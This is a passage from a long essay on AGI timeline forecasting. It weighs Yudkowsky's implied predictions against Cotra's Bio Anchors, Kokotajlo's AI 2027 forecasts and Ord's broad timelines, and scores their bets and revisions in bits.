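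It can also make sense to plan for a date well before one's median. Karnofsky had written in his reply that he and Cotra moved their estimates to later dates because the burden of proof lay with anyone predicting something so drastic. Edouard Harris commented that this may be right when forecasting AGI, but that the burden reverses when deciding what to do about it. He argued that people who expect AGI more than a generation away find it too easy to put off preparing, while people who prepare early leave everyone better placed even if AGI comes late. Karnofsky agreed, and said that although his median was about forty years away, he often acted as though 10 to 15 years remained, partly because he thought work had especially high leverage if AGI came in roughly that range.

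*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, 2026) defines leverage as a strategy's expected impact if a particular timeline turns out to be true, and says planners should consider it alongside the probability of that timeline. Suppose work aimed at early AGI does five units of good if AGI comes early and none if it comes late, while other work does one unit if AGI comes late and none if it comes early. Then the early-AGI work is better whenever the chance of an early arrival exceeds one in six. Karnofsky can therefore ignore his median but not the probability that AGI will come within 15 years, because if that probability were tiny, no plausible advantage in leverage would justify his policy.

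### Self-doubt and later dates

Humbali argues that Yudkowsky might be wrong, so he should be less certain. In his view, less certainty means a distribution with higher entropy, and spreading the probability more widely moves the median later. This argument would let forecasters correct Yudkowsky without knowing anything about AI.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Its formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible year. Entropy is 0 if a forecaster is certain of the year, 3 if they think eight years are equally likely, and 4 if they think sixteen are.

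Yudkowsky's counterexample is the overconfident forecast with a median 50,000 years away. A forecast spread evenly over the next 100,000 years has that median and an entropy of about 16.6 bits, compared with 5.9 bits for one spread evenly over the next 60 years. If more entropy always meant more humility, the longer forecast would be far humbler, and Humbali would have to recommend it to Open Philanthropy as well.

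Entropy can rise without a later median. Someone who spreads her probability evenly over the next ten years has a median of five years and an entropy of 3.3. If she leaves half of it on the first five years and spreads the other half over the following 95, her entropy rises to about 5.4 and her median stays at five years. Humbali himself, in an earlier scene of the dialogue, wants to widen the intervals around an estimate while keeping the same median.

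Commenters under the dialogue suggested a better account of self-doubt, in which someone who loses confidence in her model should move back towards her prior, meaning what she would have believed without the model. If her model gives a 70% chance of AGI by 2040, her prior gives 30% and she trusts each equally, she ends up at 50%. If her model gave only 10%, the same doubt would raise her estimate to 20%. Self-doubt can therefore move her expected date earlier or later, and the argument becomes one about what the prior should be.

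Humbali always wants to use whichever biological estimate is in circulation as the prior. In the scene set in 1988, he tells Yudkowsky to centre his uncertainty on Moravec's estimate of 2010, and later he wants to use the computation in evolution. Yudkowsky replies that a base rate has to come from something sufficiently similar, and that a person may have good reasons for being more confident than his critics. Karnofsky did not demand that everyone adopt such a prior, and wrote that Bio Anchors gives people who expect AGI soon on other grounds no positive reason to change their minds. He argued that they lacked strong arguments and bore a burden of proof, which amounts to starting from a prior that puts AGI later. Yudkowsky's counterexample defeats the argument from entropy but does not address this disagreement over the prior.

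### The title "AI 2027"

In 2025 Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers in 2027. Yudkowsky said in December 2025 that the title had made him shake his head. He thought it was "sacrificing credibility come 2027" for short-term gains, at the expense of more cooperative people. He had not objected earlier because he expected no one to listen. He also complained that people traded timelines "as if they were astrological signs".

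Kokotajlo replied that his team would probably have chosen another title if Yudkowsky had complained. They had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project, before it had a name, and Kokotajlo had argued for a while for "What Superintelligence Looks Like", so an objection would have strengthened his case. Yudkowsky noted that he may have made a mistake by not objecting. Kokotajlo then found the survey the team had used to choose the title. His first two choices had both contained "2027", and with hindsight he thought only his third, which had no year, would have been better.

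Habryka disagreed with Yudkowsky more directly. He argued that people who believe AGI is that close should say so loudly and publicly, so that others can treat the problem with appropriate urgency and the believers can admit they were wrong if AGI does not arrive. He also said he had some influence over the project and would have listened to an objection.

A failed public prediction damages the speaker's credibility but gives everyone else information, so Yudkowsky and Habryka could both be right about the same one. *AI 2027* described 2027 as a plausible year, and perhaps the single most likely one, for events that would more probably come later, so it was not quite a prediction. One author explained that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that they did not want to rewrite a nearly finished draft when he moved it to 2028. If 2027 passes without these events, many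 people will think *AI 2027* has been refuted, although its stated probabilities allowed for that outcome. Yudkowsky's complaint is a good objection to putting a single year on the cover, but a much weaker one to the probability distribution behind it, which few people who saw only the title would have known about.

Another commenter doubted that the title would matter much, arguing that few people will criticize the scenario for its date if AI has advanced so far by the end of 2027 that nobody expects it to remain a normal technology. If AI has not advanced that far, calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have prevented the criticism.

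### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord largely agreed with Yudkowsky that the uncertainty probably won't clear until events are upon us, but concluded that this gives planners more need for a distribution. He argued for "broad timelines" in place of short or long ones. He wrote that well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range must think his peers are very unlikely to see things more clearly than he does. This is a more careful version of Humbali's appeal to self-doubt, since it can widen a distribution in both directions. Ord gave his own distribution for when AI would be powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, and would already be doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. The median was 2038, and the middle 80% ran from three years away to a hundred.

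He warned officials against picking whichever credible date suited them, and compared this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He thought governments should prepare more for an early arrival, but that people already working on AI risk might be neglecting the later dates. By then, different politicians, leading companies and AI methods could make today's plans obsolete and open up new ones. He had once thought it was too late to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have an effect. He then realised that with only a one in five chance of transformative AI in that time, the book would keep about 80% of its expected value. He could not have made that calculation if he had planned only for AI arriving in two years.

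Several readers accepted the wide distribution but rejected the advice. One put a 50% chance on AI research being fully automated within five years, but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. This reader argued that those worlds are riskier and offer more leverage, and that work done for an early AGI usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work done for a late AGI is less often useful if it comes early. Another doubted that people were preparing properly for an early arrival, having seen almost no research on how problems other than alignment would be solved in time.

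Another reader asked Ord how to explain this to friends who would need "an hour and a large napkin" to understand a distribution. Ord thought most people, given a single year, would feel entitled to complain if nothing had happened by then. He suggested telling the friends that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

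## Whether he forecasts anyway, and how to score it

Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ord have all published probabilities that can be judged against later events. Yudkowsky criticises theirs without publishing his own, which his critics think is unfair. They say he has been forecasting all along through bets, jokes and warnings, in terms too loose to score. One of them told him in 2025 that it was "bad manners" to criticise people for clear predictions when he had made none himself.

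### The evidence for an implied date

In 2017 Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone before 1 January 2030. Taken literally, the bet implies at least a 50% chance of extinction by then, and at least as high a chance of AGI. Because Yudkowsky couldn't collect if he won, Caplan paid him $100 at the start, and Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity survives. The bet is therefore partly a loan, at about 5.5% interest a year above inflation, and someone happy to borrow at that rate could accept the terms while giving extinction no chance at all. The bet shows that Yudkowsky didn't find 2030 absurdly early, but it can't establish his median date for AGI.

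In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, he wrote on Twitter that he expected AGI to take "surprisingly long from here". He added that parents conceiving that day "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten, which would be in 2028 or 2029. One critic generously took "fair chance" to mean 50%, giving a median for extinction in late 2028, but the phrase could as easily mean 30% or 70%. On any of these readings, he thought extinction within about six years was a serious possibility, so the tweet is stronger evidence than the bet.

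His March 2023 article calling on governments to "shut it all down" describes the grief of watching a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking she will not get to grow up. A child that age would reach adulthood around 2035. The passage conveys an expectation of catastrophe before then, but a parent might feel that grief whether the probability was 30% or 90%.

He has also used Manifold, a play-money prediction site, to buy shares in AI wiping out humanity by 2030 at prices up to 40%. A trader who buys at 40% normally thinks the true chance is higher. But a buyer who turned out to be right could never collect, because everyone would be dead, so Yudkowsky may have been buying to make a point. If 40% was his real estimate, his median for extinction was later than 2030, though his median for AGI could have been earlier.

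One commenter left out the Caplan bet, combined the other items with Yudkowsky's 2021 admission about his median, and arrived at 2029, with very wide error bars. Another, who included the bet, put Yudkowsky's implied median for an AI capable of destroying humanity between 2028 and 2030. Both treat remarks from different years as describing a single distribution. In 2017, the year of the bet, MIRI reported that its researchers' combined estimate was a medium-to-high probability of no AGI by 2035, but it did not publish the individual figures. Either Yudkowsky was far from his colleagues that year or the bet overstates what he believed. The evidence supports a median before 2040 fairly well, but it doesn't show whether that median was 2029 or 2036.

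### Christiano asks for bets

In November 2021 Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose. Christiano thought Yudkowsky kept claiming that events had confirmed his view of sudden, discontinuous change without having said beforehand what he expected. He argued that if the two of them made the same predictions for the next five years, Yudkowsky should not say afterwards that events had supported his view.

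Yudkowsky answered that he and Christiano disagreed mainly about the end. He expected business as usual until the world began to end sharply, while Christiano expected smooth growth all the way, and both would extrapolate straight lines in the meantime. He suggested that Christiano write down his picture of the next five years, so that Yudkowsky could object to parts of it or Christiano could get the credit. He also told Christiano that being unsurprised by GPT-3 in retrospect was not enough and that it mattered to have said so in advance, preferably in public, which is close to what Yudkowsky's critics ask of him.

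Christiano did not think the suggestion would work. If one person thinks crazy things happen often and the other thinks they happen rarely, the second can offer only boring predictions. He wanted Yudkowsky to give, say, 12% to several surprises that Christiano put at 4%. Over eight such bets, Christiano would gain a factor of two in credibility if none of the surprises happened, and Yudkowsky would gain a factor of roughly 1.5 if one did.

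Yudkowsky and Christiano managed to agree on one bet. Yudkowsky wrote that he "would not be surprised at all" if, in 2024, AI met the International Mathematical Olympiad challenge, which requires a gold medal in the main contest for school students. Christiano put the probability of that at about 1%. Yudkowsky then gave at least 16% for AI meeting the challenge by the end of 2025. A reader could easily have taken "not surprised at all" to mean 50%, and "fair chance" in the remark about kindergarten is ambiguous in the same way.

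Christiano recorded the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. After looking up past problems and medal thresholds, he gave an 8% probability to an AI winning gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025, and he took Yudkowsky's probability to be 16%. They would score the bet in bits. A forecaster gains one bit over another by giving twice the probability to what happened, so Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit if an AI won gold. Otherwise, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit.

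Yudkowsky won. In July 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed the result. Both men had thought it unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it a higher probability. Christiano had also put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem and invited Yudkowsky to bet on it. Yudkowsky did not take that bet, and neither model solved the sixth problem.

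Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. The medal was therefore evidence about timelines, at least for him, but it was much weaker evidence about who forecasts them well. Christiano called the bet a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in, and he mostly agreed when a commenter objected that doubling the weight on Yudkowsky would be far too strong a response. The medal may also have been less informative than it looked. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved.

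Their other disagreements were harder to turn into bets. Yudkowsky had named some events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. In the comments under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. But he admitted that it was hard for Yudkowsky to win such a bet before 2045 unless the world ended. Yudkowsky's boldest predictions are about a period when nobody will be settling bets, which makes betting on them difficult but is also convenient for him.

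### The 2022 dispute over his track record

In May 2022, a forecaster writing as Jotto999 posted the most direct attack on Yudkowsky's reputation, *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. It compares him to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, says nobody can predict when one will come, and takes credit after every fall in the market. Jotto999 argued that to earn prestige as a forecaster, a person has to register forecasts in advance, word them so that people will agree on whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck. By that standard, Yudkowsky had almost no record in 2022.

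Kokotajlo defended Yudkowsky in part. Jotto999's post originally said that Yudkowsky had claimed a great forecasting record, and Kokotajlo thought the quotations did not support this. Yudkowsky had mocked forecasters on the website Metaculus for moving their AI dates sharply when DeepMind released Gato, a single model that could play games and hold a conversation. Kokotajlo agreed with him, because Gato only combined techniques that DeepMind and others had already published. He thought Yudkowsky could reasonably believe he had better judgement about AGI than Metaculus, but would have to be "pretty delusional" to think he had a better track record. Jotto999 then changed "claimed" to "implied".

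David Johnston, one of the Metaculus forecasters, said he had mainly doubted that anyone would bother to combine those abilities in one system. Gato removed that doubt, and Johnston moved his date from 2034 to 2026. So Yudkowsky was partly mistaking uncertainty about how the question would resolve for slowness about AI. Precise questions often cause this problem, which Yudkowsky avoids by not answering them.

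Commenters also tried to score his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, but fourteen years later, careful readers who knew both men's work still could not agree on who had won. Their disagreement shows how hard it is to grade forecasts without numbers. Christiano thought Yudkowsky had done better than Hanson in predicting that general methods would beat hand-built, domain-specific ones, but that his scenario of a nine-person project taking over the world looked even less plausible than it had in 2008. Oliver Habryka replied that OpenAI had built its early language models with very small teams. Ten months later, Zack Davis counted nearly 300 names on the contributor list for GPT-4, and Habryka accepted this as evidence against his point.

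A month after Jotto999's post, Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that Yudkowsky's record was worse than he had realised before reading the old material. Garfinkel later acknowledged that his post did not explain how he found his examples, which matters for judging whether they were typical. Another commenter accused Jotto999 of a double standard for promoting Garfinkel's list of qualitative failures while refusing to count qualitative successes. The complaint is fair, and the consistent response is to give little weight to both the failures and the successes.

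### "I don't know" or "before 2050"

The argument resumed in 2025, when Yudkowsky called the 2050 median "nuts in retrospect". Habryka disagreed with that description, but also rejected the claim that Yudkowsky had made no prediction. He argued that a median "well before 2050" means 2045 at the latest and more likely 2040, which is a prediction, though an imprecise one.

Yudkowsky summarised his reply to Cotra differently: "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false". He added that he would call her timelines too long only if she insisted on a direction for her error. When a commenter asked why he had given a direction at all, Yudkowsky answered that if someone modestly offers her best estimate and he calls it invalid, she can fairly ask which way he thinks it is wrong.

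A critic replied that this left out the Caplan bet, the kindergarten remark and Yudkowsky's habit of attacking late dates far more often than early ones. The critic gave close to even odds that AI capable of destroying humanity would arrive after 2037, and thought that if it did, Yudkowsky's implied forecast would have done worse than Cotra's stated one. Habryka and this critic are both right that Yudkowsky made a prediction, because he said in advance that he expected AGI before 2050. He deserves credit if it arrives well before then, but he can't take that credit and also say that he only pleaded ignorance.

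### Working out the score

Suppose Yudkowsky's remarks implied a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, as Habryka's reading suggests. Bio Anchors gave about 25%. If AGI arrives by 2040, Yudkowsky scores log₂(50/25) = 1 bit more than Bio Anchors. If it doesn't, he scores log₂(75/50) ≈ 0.58 bits less. He would come out ahead on average only if the true chance of AGI by 2040 is above roughly 37%.

The result depends heavily on which implied forecast the scorer uses. The second and third rows below are based on his Manifold trades and the Caplan bet, taken at face value, with extinction as a stand-in for AGI.

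| Implied forecast | Bio Anchors | Yudkowsky's score if AGI comes in time | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% by 2040 | 25% | +1.0 bit | −0.58 bits |
| 40% by 2030 | 7.7% | +2.4 bits | −0.62 bits |
| 50% by 2030 | 7.7% | +2.7 bits | −0.88 bits |

If AGI arrives in 2029, an admirer can score Yudkowsky by the last row. If it arrives in 2038, an admirer can award him one bit using the first row, while a critic can deduct 0.88 bits using the last. Publishing a distribution would prevent people from choosing a row after the outcome is known, and this is the strongest practical reason for him to publish one. The Bio Anchors figures are only approximate because they concern when training becomes affordable rather than when AGI arrives.

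Comparing medians exaggerates the disagreement. In the first row, the gap between 2040 and the 2050s comes to a factor of two in the probability of AGI by 2040. One commenter gave the example of a 52-year-old American woman in 1990, who could expect to live about thirty more years. Nobody would take this to mean that she would die in 2020, since about 5% of such women died by 2005 and many lived well past 2020. A friend of Cotra's made a similar estimate for 2025 to 2036. Cotra might have given AGI about a 10% chance of arriving in that period, and forecasters with shorter timelines perhaps 40%, so they would score two bits better than Cotra if it did. That is a clear advantage, but hardly enough to call Cotra foolish.

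### What failed in Cotra's forecast

Alexander's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, helps to show why the Bio Anchors forecast was too late. According to the review, Cotra was nearly right about how much companies would spend on computing and how fast its price would fall. Her unusual anchors mattered surprisingly little because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. Using only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

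Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, and it improved by about 200%. She had relied on a study of image classifiers, where researchers had already found the easy efficiency gains, and progress at the frontier was much faster. She had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. When John Crox put measured growth rates into a 2023 successor to her model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

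A correction made with hindsight is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would have been. But Cotra wrote her inputs down, so anyone can now see which one was wrong and by how much. Nobody can check Yudkowsky's hunch that way, even though it was in the right direction. Cotra's report was also too confident. It gave less than 10% probability to dates as early as those that forecasters now consider most likely. This was partly because it used single values for uncertain growth rates, as the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn had noted.

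Cotra had shortened her timelines well before this review. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, and she later gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2031 or 2032. The later figures are for a weaker milestone than transformative AI, so the comparison is loose, but the probabilities are about five times those her 2020 model gave for the same years. Both revisions went in the direction Yudkowsky had named. A forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict which way her next revision will go, because if she could, she could make that revision immediately. Two revisions are too few to prove a bias, but they are some evidence for his claim that her error was predictable.

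### Moving later, then much earlier

Kokotajlo's dates have moved both earlier and later. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which traces his median and his co-author Eli Lifland's over several years. The April 2026 row below comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, in which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their medians about a year and a half earlier.

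| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | not recorded |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

They said they made the April change because new models could complete longer programming tasks than the group had expected, and because Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of how long a task AI must handle before it can replace a company's software engineers. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence in them.

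The large change came on 10 November, after METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI had sped up progress about 1.7 times. All of them now expect an AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group.

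Someone sympathetic to Yudkowsky could say that a median which drifts more than three years later and then jumps back contains little information. The 4% figure is the best evidence for this, since a good model should rarely produce such a surprise. But the group could report the surprise only because it had committed itself to a number, and it then published a list of possible faults in the model. The revisions also mattered less to decisions than the headlines suggested. The student choosing between six years of training and starting work now would have started work under any of Kokotajlo's forecasts since late 2022, because his median has never been more than about five years away. Lifland's forecasts might have changed her mind, because his median went from six years away in April 2025 to nine years away the following January, which could have put the chance of having enough time above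 her 60% threshold.

Not everyone accepts the new dates. Tadepalli (2026), who had largely confirmed METR's findings, wrote in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people were reacting too strongly to them. He argued that the report concerns the automation of AI research, and that those who expect AGI later usually doubt that automated research will quickly produce AI that beats experts in every field. METR's figures do not address that step. Christiano gave transformative AI only a 25% chance by 2040 in early 2022, but now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

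Yudkowsky makes an exception for people at the leading edge of research when AGI is very near, and the November forecasts look a lot like that case. They concern the next fourteen months and rest mainly on evidence from inside a leading company. If they are right, he can say that useful warning came only at the end. But nobody can tell whether a forecast falls within the exception without already knowing roughly when AGI will arrive. Yudkowsky's own test is whether the forecaster also makes bold, correct predictions about the nearer future. The group did not pass it, because in August it gave a probability of under 4% to what it concluded in November.

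Kokotajlo's earlier forecast is harder for Yudkowsky to explain. In December 2022, long before METR's evidence, Kokotajlo put his median at 2027, about five years away. If AGI arrives in 2027, he will have given useful warning from well outside Yudkowsky's exception, although he has since moved his forecast later and one success could be luck. If AGI still hasn't arrived a few years after 2027, even forecasts made with inside evidence will have failed, and Yudkowsky's exception will look too generous.
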